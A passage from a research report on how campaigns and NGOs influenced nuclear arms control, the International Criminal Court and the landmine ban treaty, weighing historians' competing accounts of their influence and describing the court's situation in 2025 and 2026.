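American leaders were not much more willing than Soviet leaders to reach an agreement. Their army was shrinking, and many of them saw the bomb as the only defence of Western Europe against a Soviet invasion. They also expected their monopoly on the bomb to last many years, although the United States had only about seven bombs at the end of 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe think that by the middle of that year the American administration had given up hope of an agreement and, like the Soviet government, was negotiating for propaganda. They also think the quarrel over the veto, which Baruch insisted on removing for treaty violations, had little practical importance, because if a state broke the treaty, the others could act against it without the Security Council.

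In December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. A former scientific adviser to the French delegation wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that the Soviet Union proposed a different scheme in 1947, close to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that it was also rejected. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

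The scientists had supplied the idea, and Oppenheimer had written much of the first American text. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better advocacy or clearer policymaking would have saved the plan, because they think the obstacles came from the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War*, which draws lessons for AI proposals, puts more weight on governments' general reluctance to give up sovereignty. The evidence better supports the rivalry explanation, since ten governments were prepared to vote for an authority with very intrusive powers, although most of them had no bomb programme to lose.

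### World federalism

Some campaigners concluded that controlling atomic energy would not be enough on its own, because rival states would find other ways to arm. World federalists wanted a world government with its own laws, courts and police, and most hoped to create it by rewriting the UN Charter. Emery Reves made the case in his bestseller *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945), and Albert Einstein publicly supported it. In 1947 several American groups merged to form the United World Federalists, which had more than 40,000 members by 1949. That year more than a hundred members of the House of Representatives sponsored a resolution to make a world federation a fundamental aim of American foreign policy. About twenty state legislatures had also declared their support.

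This support collapsed within about two years. The State Department, which had privately mocked Einstein's ideas as naive, opposed the resolution at congressional hearings in early 1950. The Korean War began that June, and opponents increasingly described world government as disloyal. Many of the state legislatures withdrew their resolutions. Ford, citing the historian Lawrence Wittner, says even the vice-president of Einstein's committee of atomic scientists lost much of his enthusiasm for American nuclear disarmament after the Soviet Union got the bomb and the Korean War began.

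The federalists had collected declarations, which were easy for legislators to support, but no major government had put their plan on the UN's agenda. When opinion changed, there was no negotiation under way that might have continued despite the change. Their organisations shrank but did not disappear, and one of them later hosted the coalition that campaigned for the International Criminal Court.

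### The International Atomic Energy Agency

Eisenhower's proposal was much more modest than the plans of 1946. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953, he suggested that the governments with nuclear programmes each hand over some uranium and fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. An international agency would store it and supply it for medicine, farming and electric power. Eisenhower hoped that the contributions would gradually reduce the stocks available for bombs, but no government had to give up weapons to take part.

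The idea came from inside the government. Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, lists it among Eisenhower's own preferred approaches to arms control, unlike the test ban that protesters later pressed on him. The one link to the atomic scientists is Oppenheimer, who in 1952 chaired a State Department panel that urged the government to speak more frankly to the public about the nuclear danger. The White House's work on such a speech eventually produced Atoms for Peace. Oppenheimer was again advising as a consultant, and Eisenhower cut off his access to secret information in the same month as the speech.

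Governments negotiated the agency's creation among themselves for three years. The Soviet Union first wanted all states to renounce the use of nuclear weapons, and objected that power reactors would spread material fit for bombs. The United States went ahead with seven other countries, mostly allies and uranium producers, and the Soviet Union joined the talks in 1955. A group of twelve countries, which now included India and Brazil, revised the draft in 1956. At the final conference in New York, attended by 81 states, India led the objections to strict inspection. The delegates compromised and adopted the statute unanimously in October 1956.

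The statute needed 18 ratifications, including at least three from Britain, Canada, France, the Soviet Union and the United States, so the agency could not start without some of the main nuclear suppliers. The United States Senate approved the statute by 67 votes to 19, and it took effect in July 1957.

Outsiders had few chances to influence the founding of the IAEA, and they were mostly asking for something else. Public protest grew after March 1954, when fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific injured the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The protesters wanted the tests to stop, which an agency to promote nuclear power would not achieve. More than a thousand scientists attended a UN conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy at Geneva in 1955, which helped build interest in the agency, but they went as members of government delegations. The IAEA would very probably have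 been created in much the same form without any mass campaign.

The IAEA did inherit part of the 1946 plan. In a chapter included in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, Rosenthal and Stern trace the agency's inspections to the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of a system that gives early warning if a country diverts nuclear material. Governments never adopted international ownership, so the agency was left with inspection, which Oppenheimer and his colleagues had considered insufficient by itself. Before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, the IAEA inspected only the plants and materials named in an agreement, usually because an exporting country had demanded inspections.

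### Knopf's study of protest

The American political scientist Jeffrey Knopf has made the most careful attempt to measure what later protest achieved. He had joined the nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s as a student and began his research to find out whether it had made any difference. He combined a statistical test with detailed studies of the campaigns against nuclear testing in the 1950s and early 1960s, anti-missile defences in the late 1960s, and the arms race in the 1980s.

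*Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf, 1998) tested whether protest affected American willingness to enter talks on strategic arms, meaning long-range nuclear weapons, during the Cold War. Using a multivariate analysis to allow for other factors, Knopf found that protest was a significant source of decisions to seek talks. Most earlier work had treated domestic politics as an obstacle to agreements, or the public as an audience that reacted to its leaders.

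The statistical result warrants caution because the United States entered few strategic arms talks in four decades, so the result depends largely on a handful of decisions. International tension can also produce both protest and a government's own wish to negotiate, so the two could rise together even if neither caused the other. Ford complains that Knopf pays too little attention to the international security situation in general. The case studies partly address these concerns by tracing what officials intended before a campaign grew and what they did afterwards.

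Knopf identifies three ways in which protest reached American policy:

- Politicians feared losing the votes of people who cared about arms control.
- Protesters joined forces with members of Congress and other influential people who shared some of their aims.
- Officials picked up campaigners' ideas and used them in arguments within the government.

He concludes from the cases that protest had the most influence on agenda-setting. It could make a government act on nuclear danger in general or give one proposal priority. Once serious negotiations began, it had little influence on the terms. Civil society groups could become useful again at ratification if they supported the treaty and worked with a president who wanted the Senate to approve it.

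### Eisenhower and nuclear testing

Eisenhower was interested in arms control but not naturally inclined to ban nuclear tests. During the 1956 presidential election, the Democratic candidate, Adlai Stevenson, called for an end to hydrogen bomb tests. In 1957 the World Council of Churches supported a ban, as did the first Pugwash conference, a meeting of scientists from both sides of the Cold War. The US Atomic Energy Commission also admitted to Congress that year that fallout might cause cancer and genetic damage. Knopf finds that the combined American and international pressure led the administration to realise that any arms talks would have to give testing top priority. Talks on a ban opened in Geneva in October 1958, and the nuclear powers suspended their tests while they negotiated.

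Ford reads the same history differently, using details from Knopf's own book to argue that Eisenhower refused a ban until it suited American security. American scientists first had to show that they could test underground and detect Soviet tests. Eisenhower's advisers also thought that another round of Soviet tests in the atmosphere might let the Soviet Union correct a fault in its hydrogen bomb, which made an early halt attractive. These points show that Eisenhower did not simply give in to protest. They do less to weaken Knopf's main claim, which is that protest put testing first on the agenda and governments then bargained over it largely for their own reasons.

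The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed in August 1963 under President John F. Kennedy, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron (2020) explains it mainly by the interests of the two superpowers. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, both wanted to settle the conflict over Germany, and a ban on atmospheric tests would make it much harder for West Germany to develop a bomb. The treaty became part of an unspoken bargain in which the Soviet Union left West Berlin alone and West Germany stayed without nuclear weapons. On this account, protest does not explain why the two governments agreed in 1963, but it may explain why they were already discussing a test ban.

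Campaigners also had a role in ratification. Kennedy was unsure he had the two-thirds majority he needed in the Senate, and his staff worked with a citizens' committee that campaigned for the treaty. His Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, told senators that the treaty could increase American nuclear superiority, because the United States was better at testing underground. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. It is not clear whether the campaign or McNamara's argument mattered more to the vote, but each addressed a different group of doubters.

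Protesters had demanded an end to nuclear testing. The treaty ended most of the fallout, but the United States carried out more tests after it than before. The treaty also created no institution. A complete ban would have needed inspections on Soviet territory to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. The United States wanted about seven a year, while the Soviet Union offered two or three. Governments could detect atmospheric tests from abroad, so the partial ban avoided the dispute over inspectors that had helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

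### The anti-missile protests

The protests of the late 1960s opposed the anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, which was meant to shoot down incoming Soviet or Chinese warheads. Knopf links these protests to the talks that produced the ABM Treaty and the first limits on strategic missiles in 1972. This is his weakest case because, as he concedes, President Lyndon Johnson had put such talks on the agenda when there was no sizeable protest against nuclear weapons.

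There is better evidence of an effect on Johnson's successor, Richard Nixon, who wanted missile defences partly to bargain with. In August 1969 the Senate approved money for them by a single vote. Cameron, who otherwise stresses the superpowers' own interests, thinks domestic discontent had the most direct influence on Nixon's approach to the talks. But he attributes that discontent mainly to the backlash against the Vietnam War, so the protests against the missiles may deserve only a little of the credit.

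### Reagan and the nuclear freeze

The freeze campaign proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, wrote its founding appeal in 1980. The campaign spread through town meetings, churches and state referendums, and in June 1982 up to a million people demonstrated in New York. In 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution, but the Senate did not.

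President Ronald Reagan wanted to delay arms talks until the United States had largely completed a huge programme of new weapons. Knopf concludes that the campaign made him meet the Soviets earlier than he intended and made his officials work out their own proposals faster. The case for influence is reasonably strong, because the government had stated its preference and changed its timing while the pressure was high. Cameron also thinks protests in America and Europe played a role in Reagan's move towards talks.

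The campaign had almost no effect on the terms. Neither government adopted a freeze. Ford points out that the first American proposal in the strategic arms talks, in June 1982, would have allowed 110 large missiles on each side. This would have been enough for all 100 MX missiles that the United States planned to build, which were among the protesters' main targets.

Ford's strongest example is the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union had deployed new missiles aimed at Western Europe in the 1970s, and NATO responded by deciding to station American ones there. Huge crowds demanded that NATO cancel the plan. Reagan went ahead in 1983, and Ford argues that the Soviet government agreed to ban the whole class of weapons only because it then faced American missiles. If so, cancelling the deployment would have prevented the treaty. His argument plausibly explains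 the treaty's terms, but it explains less well why Reagan proposed the ban as early as 1981, when European governments were under intense public pressure. In an earlier article, Knopf argued that the European protests helped bring the treaty about.

### How much credit the movement deserves

Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the disarmament movement, makes much larger claims than Knopf. He says a worldwide citizens' campaign was the primary cause of modern nuclear arms control, and that public pressure helped prevent nuclear war. He gives anti-nuclear pressure most of the credit for the agreements between Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and partly blames the movement's weakness in the early 1970s for the arms build-up that followed.

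Ford, a former American Assistant Secretary of State who supports nuclear deterrence, thinks that Wittner and Knopf both overstate their case and that American leaders did best when they resisted the protesters. He is largely persuasive against Wittner, because the test ban depended on a settlement over Germany, and the treaties of the late 1980s depended on changes in Soviet policy that Western campaigners did not control. His criticism is weaker against Knopf, whose narrower claim is mostly about when talks began and what they covered.

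In 2018 Knopf speculated that protest may also work less directly, by keeping nuclear danger in the news and so forcing leaders and officials to spend time learning about it. There is some evidence that the freeze campaign brought out Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons. Knopf thinks the meetings on the human consequences of nuclear war that preceded the 2017 nuclear ban treaty may have done more than the treaty itself to reduce the danger, at least in the short run.

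The ratification finding may also be less useful now than it was in 1963. According to *Brakeman or booster?*, which compares 24 American treaty decisions between 1963 and 2021, the strength of conservative treaty sceptics in the Senate has contributed to the decline of arms control since the Cold War. A campaign that helps a willing president may not be enough when a firm minority of senators opposes treaties in general.

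### Pressure on democracies and dictatorships

Critics have long objected that protest puts far more pressure on democracies than on dictatorships. Campaigns work on leaders who answer to voters, and during the Cold War only one side had such leaders. Ford argues that a successful campaign weakens the democracies' defences and leaves their opponents' weapons untouched. In the early 1980s an official of the Soviet Peace Committee said that public and official opinion were the same in Soviet society. In 1980 the Soviet authorities sent the physicist Andrei Sakharov, their best-known critic, into internal exile.

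Soviet leaders understood this advantage and tried to use it. They financed the World Peace Council, which supported Soviet policy and blamed the West for the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Soviet intelligence services also secretly passed money to Western disarmament groups. Ford's best example of an effect is President Jimmy Carter's decision in 1978 to put off producing the neutron bomb, a warhead designed to kill mainly by radiation, after a public campaign that the Soviet Union had encouraged. Ford accepts, however, that Moscow never controlled the independent part of the Western movement, which criticised both sides at least sometimes.

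The objection applies more to some demands than to others. Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament wanted the country to give up its weapons whatever the Soviet Union did, which would have disarmed only one side. The freeze and the test ban required the American and Soviet governments to agree, so pressure on Washington could produce a treaty only if Moscow also accepted it. Ford's real worry is that public pressure might still have made American negotiators settle for worse terms. Knopf's finding that protest had little effect on terms offers some reassurance.

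Another reply is that campaigners could reach the Soviet government by other means. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista studied contacts between Western and Soviet scientists and activists on nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces. He concludes that these contacts at times played a crucial role in Soviet policy, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society and strengthened the case for moderate responses. The Pugwash conferences were one such channel, though they did not always work this way. At a 1961 meeting, the Soviet scientist Alexander Topchiev defended his government's decision to resume testing.

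In 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up earthquake-monitoring stations near the main Soviet test site. Private scientists got foreign monitors onto Soviet soil, which American diplomats had failed to do since 1946. They could do so only because Gorbachev allowed it. He had stopped Soviet tests the year before and wanted to show that other countries could verify a ban.

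## How did a coalition of NGOs help create the International Criminal Court?

The International Criminal Court (ICC), in The Hague, tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and the crime of aggression (illegally waging war on another state). It can try presidents and generals as well as soldiers, but only when national courts are unable or unwilling to act. Governments adopted its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, in July 1998, and it took effect four years later.

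Hundreds of NGOs campaigned for the court through a single coalition, but governments had begun work on a court before the coalition existed. The campaigners probably had more influence on the court's powers, and on how quickly states joined it, than on the decision to create one.

### Why the idea stalled and revived

Gustave Moynier, who served with Dunant on the Red Cross committee, proposed an international criminal court in the 1870s. After the First World War, the Allies let a German court in Leipzig try accused Germans, and it sentenced only ten people. The Allied tribunals at Nuremberg and Tokyo punished leaders of the defeated states after 1945, but they were temporary.

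In 1948 the UN General Assembly asked the International Law Commission whether a permanent court was possible. Government committees drafted statutes in 1951 and 1953, but the Assembly shelved the work because states could not agree on a definition of aggression. Welch and Watkins (2011), in *Extending Enforcement*, also blame the Cold War, governments' fears for their sovereignty and distrust of the UN. Mass killings in Bangladesh, Burundi and Cambodia in the 1970s led to no international trials at the time.

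A few private advocates kept promoting the idea. Two of them, the former Nuremberg prosecutor Benjamin Ferencz and the law professor Robert Woetzel, advised A. N. R. Robinson, the prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, who had known Woetzel at Oxford. In 1989 Robinson asked the General Assembly to consider a court for drug traffickers, because small Caribbean states feared they could not prosecute traffickers alone. The Assembly referred the question to the International Law Commission. According to Marlies Glasius, author of a book on the court's creation, some governments, including the American one, expected the Commission to stall. Instead it widened the proposal to cover genocide and war crimes, and finished a draft statute in 1994.

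By then wars had changed what governments were willing to do. The UN Security Council set up a temporary tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in 1993 and another for Rwanda in 1994, after about 800,000 people were killed there. James Crawford, who led the Commission's drafting, thought governments would not have acted so fast on a Caribbean proposal without these tribunals, the media coverage of atrocities and the collapse of government authority in several countries. Private advocates deserve some credit for the idea, but the wars seem to have done more to make governments act on it.

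### The Coalition

On 10 February 1995, about 25 NGOs met in New York and founded the Coalition for the International Criminal Court. Christopher Hall, a lawyer at Amnesty International, and William Pace of the World Federalist Movement had arranged the meeting. They mainly wanted to get NGOs into the UN talks and obtain the documents. Pace later said that most of those present thought a court was more likely in 2098 than in 1998.

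The World Federalist Movement, which continued the federalist campaigns of the 1940s, housed the Coalition, and Pace ran it. Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch had far more money and members, but smaller groups might have resented being led by them. The federalists were small and willing to stay in the background.

To join, an NGO only had to return a form endorsing a just and effective court. The Coalition asked for a fair, effective court independent of the Security Council, and it generally took no position where its members disagreed, for example on whether to include aggression. These loose terms helped it grow to more than 800 groups by July 1998. The Ford and MacArthur foundations and the European Commission helped pay for staff and conferences. Sympathetic governments later gave money too, so the Coalition was not wholly independent of the governments it worked with.

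### The preparatory sessions

In December 1994, two months before the Coalition's first meeting, the General Assembly set up a committee to discuss the draft statute. The committee met twice in 1995 and decided that states should create the court by treaty rather than by Assembly resolution. Six preparatory sessions followed in New York between March 1996 and April 1998.

The Coalition could not book rooms at the UN, so it asked the Netherlands and New Zealand to book them. Its members also met in coffee shops and the delegates' lounge, where they could easily find diplomats. Pace estimated that more than 90 per cent of his staff's work was serving NGOs, governments and the UN. Individual members did most of the lobbying on particular issues.

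From late 1995 the Coalition worked closely with a like-minded group of states that wanted a strong court. The group began with ten to fifteen members and had about sixty by the final conference. Argentina, Canada, the Netherlands and Norway were among the most active early members. The group pressed for a fixed conference date to keep the talks from dragging on. Adriaan Bos, the Dutch lawyer who chaired the preparatory sessions, and his Canadian successor, Philippe Kirsch, put members of the group in charge of many of the subgroups that negotiated the text.

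Britain joined the group in December 1997, seven months after Labour won a general election, breaking with the other permanent members of the Security Council. Human Rights Watch's *International Criminal Court* (1999) calls this an important turning point. British NGOs had lobbied for the change, but so had other European governments.

NGOs also helped organise conferences in regions where governments had paid the talks little attention. In February 1998 an African human rights network brought more than sixty Senegalese lawyers, activists and officials together in Dakar. The next day Senegal's president opened a meeting there for twenty African governments, which the NGO No Peace Without Justice co-sponsored. Human Rights Watch thought the quality of the African delegations at the next preparatory session reflected this growing interest. A year after the Dakar meetings, Senegal became the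 first state to ratify the treaty.

### Five weeks in Rome

The final conference opened in Rome on 15 June 1998, with nearly 150 governments and about 1,700 diplomats. The draft contained at least 1,700 passages in brackets, which marked wording that delegates had not agreed on. About fifty delegations, mostly from developing countries, had attended none of the preparatory sessions.

The Coalition divided its members into about a dozen teams, each following one part of the text. Four to eight people usually watched a working group's open sessions and reported on them. Many small delegations relied on these reports because they could not attend every meeting. Members also formed caucuses on subjects such as women's rights and victims. The larger NGOs wrote legal papers, which some delegates quoted in debate. The World Federalist Movement raised money to bring more than sixty experts to Rome,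 many of them from developing countries, and the Coalition lent experts and interns to some delegations.

Its staff also recorded speeches and counted how many governments supported each position on the main disputes. They gave the counts to delegates and published them in a daily conference newspaper. Richard Dicker of Human Rights Watch recalled that one count showed about 79 per cent of states favoured a stronger court, and that many delegations faxed the results to their capitals. The counts helped undecided governments see that the United States spoke for a minority. Campaigners had an interest in a high figure, but 81 per cent of the states in the final vote supported the statute, so the count was probably about right.

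NGOs could not attend the closed sessions, where governments did most of the serious bargaining. They were also much weaker in some regions. Few Arab groups took part in the Coalition, and no Asian NGO produced a paper during the preparatory sessions.

### Three disputed clauses

The International Law Commission's 1994 draft would have let the prosecutor investigate only after a complaint from a state or a referral from the Security Council. NGOs wanted a prosecutor who could open cases on information from victims and other sources, because governments rarely accuse each other's officials. The United States opposed this, partly because it feared political cases against its soldiers. The Rome Statute lets the prosecutor open cases without a request from a state or the Security Council, but a panel of judges must approve the investigation. The evidence that NGOs influenced this provision is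 fairly good, because Amnesty International called for an independent prosecutor in October 1994, about a year before the like-minded group formed and adopted the same aim.

The 1994 draft also barred the court from prosecuting cases that arose from any conflict the Security Council was dealing with as a threat to peace, unless the Council gave permission. Any one of the five permanent members could have vetoed that permission. NGOs wanted the Council to have no power to block cases, while most of the permanent members wanted to keep control. In August 1997 Lionel Yee, a government lawyer from Singapore, proposed that the Council should have to vote to stop a case, for up to a year at a time, so that a single veto would let the case continue. The conference adopted this rule, which gave campaigners most of what they wanted, although a government had devised it. The Council used this power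 in July 2002, when the United States obtained a year's exemption for peacekeepers from states that had not joined the court.

NGOs lost on the question of whom the court could try. Many wanted it to be able to prosecute these crimes wherever they happened, and Germany proposed something close to this. The United States threatened to oppose the court actively if the statute contained any such rule. South Korea then suggested that the court could act if any one of four states accepted its authority:

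- the state where the crime happened
- the accused person's own state
- the state holding the accused
- the victims' own state

The final text kept only the first two. Human Rights Watch says that negotiators dropped the others to placate the United States, and calls this the treaty's main weakness. A government that stays out of the court can commit crimes against its own people at home without facing a case, unless the Security Council refers the matter. The United States still did not support the treaty, because the court could try Americans for crimes committed in a member state.

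Campaigners did better on crimes against women, where their opponents were mainly Arab governments and the Vatican. A women's caucus pressed for clauses on sexual violence. The statute lists rape and forced pregnancy among the crimes the court can try, and requires members to seek a fair balance of men and women when they elect judges.

### The vote and ratification

Kirsch found that governments would not compromise on the main disputes one at a time, so on the night of 16 July he circulated a complete text for them to accept or reject. The next evening India proposed an amendment to ban nuclear weapons, and the United States proposed one to exempt citizens of non-member states who were carrying out official duties. Norway moved that the conference take no action on either amendment, and won both votes easily. The United States then called for a vote on the whole statute, which passed by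 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions.

Nobody recorded how each state voted. Welch and Watkins think China, Iraq, Israel, Libya, Qatar and Yemen probably joined the United States in voting against. Britain, France and Russia voted in favour. France had first secured a clause that let new members opt out of the court's authority over war crimes for seven years.

The Coalition then campaigned for the sixty ratifications the statute needed to take effect. It concentrated on one country each month and helped governments draft national laws. In April 2002, ten states handed in their ratifications at a single ceremony so that no one country could claim to be the sixtieth. The statute took effect on 1 July. The Coalition for the ICC's *When hope and history rhyme* says that experts had expected this to take decades, and credits civil society for the speed.

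The Coalition had an easier task than this suggests, because the like-minded group had about as many members as the statute needed ratifications. Rich democracies differed over joining, but by August 2010, 25 of the 27 states in the UN's Western group had ratified, compared with only one of 18 in the Middle East and North Africa. The scarcity of Arab NGOs in the campaign may help explain this gap, but governments that restrict NGOs also have their own reasons to avoid the court.

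### How much the Coalition changed

Welch and Watkins credit the court's creation to cooperation between NGOs and a group of mostly small states. Their account relies heavily on interviews with the Coalition's leaders, especially Pace, so it is close to the campaigners' own view. Hill, who thinks NGOs took part in making the law, adds that NGOs could do some things that governments found difficult, such as publicly shaming other states.

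Pearson (2006), in *Non-Governmental Organizations and the International Criminal Court*, interviewed participants and found that NGOs mattered as experts and sources of information, and that their network was essential to their visibility. However, their role remained improvised and insecure because states still controlled the process. Bann (2000), in *The Non-Governmental Organization Coalition for an International Criminal Court*, notes that Northern and Western groups had an advantage within the network. Even Human Rights Watch, one of the Coalition's founders, wrote that the like-minded states drove the negotiations and that NGOs reinforced those states' efforts.

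Comparing the 1994 draft with the Rome Statute is the best available way to see what changed during the campaign. The court gained an independent prosecutor and much more freedom from the Security Council. However, Crawford says the Commission kept its draft modest to avoid scaring the United States, and that this left room for later pressure to produce a stronger court. Governments might therefore have gone beyond the draft even without NGOs.

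The like-minded states also wanted many of the same things as the Coalition, so it is hard to separate the two groups' influence. Without the Coalition, governments would probably still have negotiated a court, because the process had already started. They might have taken longer, and the undecided delegations would have known less about the text and each other's positions. This might have made it easier for the United States to win further concessions.

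### The court in 2025 and 2026

The ICC has 125 members, but the United States, China, Russia, India and Israel have not joined. Its arrest warrants for Russian President Vladimir Putin and Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu have brought it into conflict with some of these states. According to Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026), the leaders of China, Russia and the United States declared in November 2026 that bodies such as the court should not "abuse their jurisdiction".

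The American government objects to the court's warrants for Israeli leaders and to its investigation of American forces in Afghanistan. It began sanctioning court officials in February 2025, and on 9 October 2026 it extended the sanctions to the whole court. Libnanews' *CPI* (2026) reports that temporary licences allow members' contributions, salaries and some running costs until 7 April 2027. The court has replaced Microsoft products with open-source software and paid some salaries in advance, according to Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* (2026). A medical project for victims fell more than a year behind after a partner withdrew because of the sanctions.

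The pressure has also reached the NGOs that support the court. The United States has sanctioned three Palestinian rights organisations. The Independent's *What to know about the International Criminal Court* (2025) reported that two American human rights groups pulled out of events at the members' annual assembly in December 2025 because they feared breaking the sanctions. Members moved the 2026 assembly from New York to The Hague, partly because of visa restrictions on NGO representatives, according to the ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026). Human Rights Watch and three other groups sued in an American court in August to overturn the sanctions.

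The United States wants the court to try only citizens of its member states, which is more than the United States asked for in its final amendment at Rome. According to *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026), diplomats have discussed clarifying when the court can prosecute the leaders of non-member states, and exempting soldiers on international missions. The diplomats thought members were unlikely to agree to blanket immunity for non-members' citizens. The European Union said on 2 December that it was ready to take "all necessary measures" to protect the court, but EFE's *La UE se declara dispuesta a adoptar “todas las medidas necesarias”* (2026) reported no concrete steps.

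Seven of the court's 125 members have begun to withdraw, a process that takes a year. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, all under military rule, accused the court of "neocolonial repression". Chad announced its departure four days after an American official asked it to reconsider its membership, according to the Associated Press' *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (2026). Venezuela, Naoero (formerly Nauru) and Tajikistan have also given notice. Hungary had planned to leave, but its parliament reversed the decision in May 2026 after a change of government. In July 2026, members removed the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, for serious misconduct.

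The court has no police force, so it depends on governments to arrest suspects. Hungary did not arrest Netanyahu when he visited in 2025, as Quell's *Hungary’s parliament votes to remain a member of the International Criminal Court* (2026) recounts, and Tajikistan has twice failed to arrest Putin. The Philippines left the court in 2019 under President Rodrigo Duterte, but a later government arrested him and sent him to The Hague in 2025. His trial, over killings in his "war on drugs", opened on 30 November 2026.

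## How did the landmine campaign get a treaty without the great powers?

Anti-personnel landmines explode when a person steps on them or comes close, and they can stay in the ground for decades after a war. In December 1997, 122 governments signed a treaty banning them, five years after a few NGOs launched a campaign for a ban. The United States, Russia and China did not sign. The campaign succeeded without them mainly because governments that supported a ban left the UN talks, where every state had a veto, and negotiated the treaty separately.

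The treaty created a rule and, later, a small office, but no large agency. Campaigners have since used the same method against cluster munitions, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons. It has worked less well against weapons that the great powers value more.

### Making mines a humanitarian question

The Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation and Medico International, a German relief organisation, started the campaign in November 1991, according to RFE/RL's *Nobel Peace Prize Awarded To Landmine Group* (1997). They and four other groups formally launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992, and more than 1,000 organisations had joined by 1997. *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (Williams, 1999) describes a looser structure than the coalition for the International Criminal Court had. Jody Williams coordinated the campaign, but it had no central office, and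 each member chose the work that suited it.

At first, governments treated mines as ordinary weapons. A protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, put only minimal limits on their use. Rutherford (2000), in *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda*, notes that all states still agreed in 1994 that mines were legal. He argues that NGOs changed this by shifting attention from the military usefulness of mines to the harm they did to civilians.

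The campaigners had good evidence because many of them worked in mined areas, clearing fields, treating the wounded and fitting artificial limbs. They publicised victims' stories and striking statistics, such as an estimate that mines killed more than 24,000 people a year. These figures were rough, but governments had little better information of their own.

Retired officers helped answer the objection that soldiers needed mines. In 1996 the Vietnam veterans' group published an open letter to President Bill Clinton in the New York Times. According to Faure-Brac's notes on a Human Rights Watch report, 15 retired military figures signed it. They included Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the American-led forces in the 1991 Gulf War. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which also wanted a ban, commissioned a study that found little evidence that mines had decided battles. Politicians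 could then support a ban without seeming to put their own troops at risk.

Rutherford lost both legs after a mine explosion in Somalia and worked for the campaign, so he was not a neutral observer. He also quotes a Canadian diplomat who said the arms control agenda was bare at the time, which left negotiators free to take up a new subject. Still, the dates support his main claim. No state had a comprehensive ban when the campaign began, and Belgium passed the first one in March 1995. Rutherford accepts that military interests can explain which states signed, but argues that they cannot explain why governments began to discuss a ban.

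### From Geneva to Ottawa

Governments first tried to strengthen the CCW's rules on mines in talks that ran from September 1995 to May 1996. The talks worked by consensus and produced a tighter protocol that still allowed mines. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Nobel Peace Prize 1997* quotes Williams as saying the protocol had "loopholes so big you could drive a tank through them".

While these talks were going on, the campaigners invited governments that supported a ban to a series of lunches in Geneva. Nine countries came to the first, in January 1996, and 17 came to the last, where Canada offered to host a conference of governments that wanted a ban.

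At the Ottawa conference in October 1996, Canada let governments take part fully only if they accepted a declaration in favour of a ban. The others could attend as observers. RFK Human Rights' *Protection from landmines and non violence* counts 50 full participants and 24 observers. This condition kept opponents from weakening the proposal, which they could easily have done under the CCW's rules.

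Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed the conference by challenging the participants to conclude a treaty within a year. He had not warned most of them, and Williams says that even governments that sincerely wanted a ban were horrified. But they had just publicly supported a ban, so it was hard to refuse. The states that took up the idea included Austria, Belgium, Norway and South Africa, as well as Angola and Bosnia, where mines were a serious problem. Austria prepared the draft.

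This series of talks, called the Ottawa Process, ended in Oslo in September 1997. The delegates there could adopt a text by a two-thirds vote. The United States attended and asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign. Williams thinks this was the first time smaller powers had resisted a superpower's pressure to weaken a treaty.

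The treaty needed ratification by any 40 states to enter into force, so members did not have to wait for the great powers. Canada, Ireland and Mauritius ratified at the signing ceremony, and the treaty took effect on 1 March 1999. Rutherford calls this the fastest entry into force of any major international agreement.

Both the campaigners and Canada's government seem to have been necessary. Governments adopted the 1996 protocol five months before the Ottawa conference, so it is a good guide to what they would have agreed to without separate talks. Canada broke with normal diplomacy to start those talks, but it could count on dozens of governments only because the campaign had already made a ban respectable.

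### Why a small office was enough

The treaty requires members to stop using, making and trading anti-personnel mines, destroy their stocks, clear mined land and help victims. Experts discussed verification at a meeting in Bonn in April 1997, but governments did not create an inspectorate. Members report on their progress each year and can ask one another for explanations. In 2001 they set up a support unit in Geneva with only a few staff.

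The campaign does much of the monitoring itself. It has published the *Landmine Monitor* since 1999. Its researchers around the world record who uses and makes mines, how much land has been cleared, and how many people have been hurt. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) describes the 200-page latest edition. Unusually, the people who demanded the rule also check whether governments keep it, without any official power to enter a country or punish a violation.

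This was enough for mines because cheating was fairly visible and not very dangerous to other members. Mines injure people where deminers, doctors and journalists can often find the evidence. A government that secretly kept some gained only a minor defensive weapon, whereas secret nuclear bombs could threaten its neighbours' survival. Members could also benefit without universal membership, since clearing a field in Mozambique saved lives whether or not China had signed.

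The lack of enforcement still has a cost. If a member openly breaks the rule, the others can do little beyond criticising it.

### Cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

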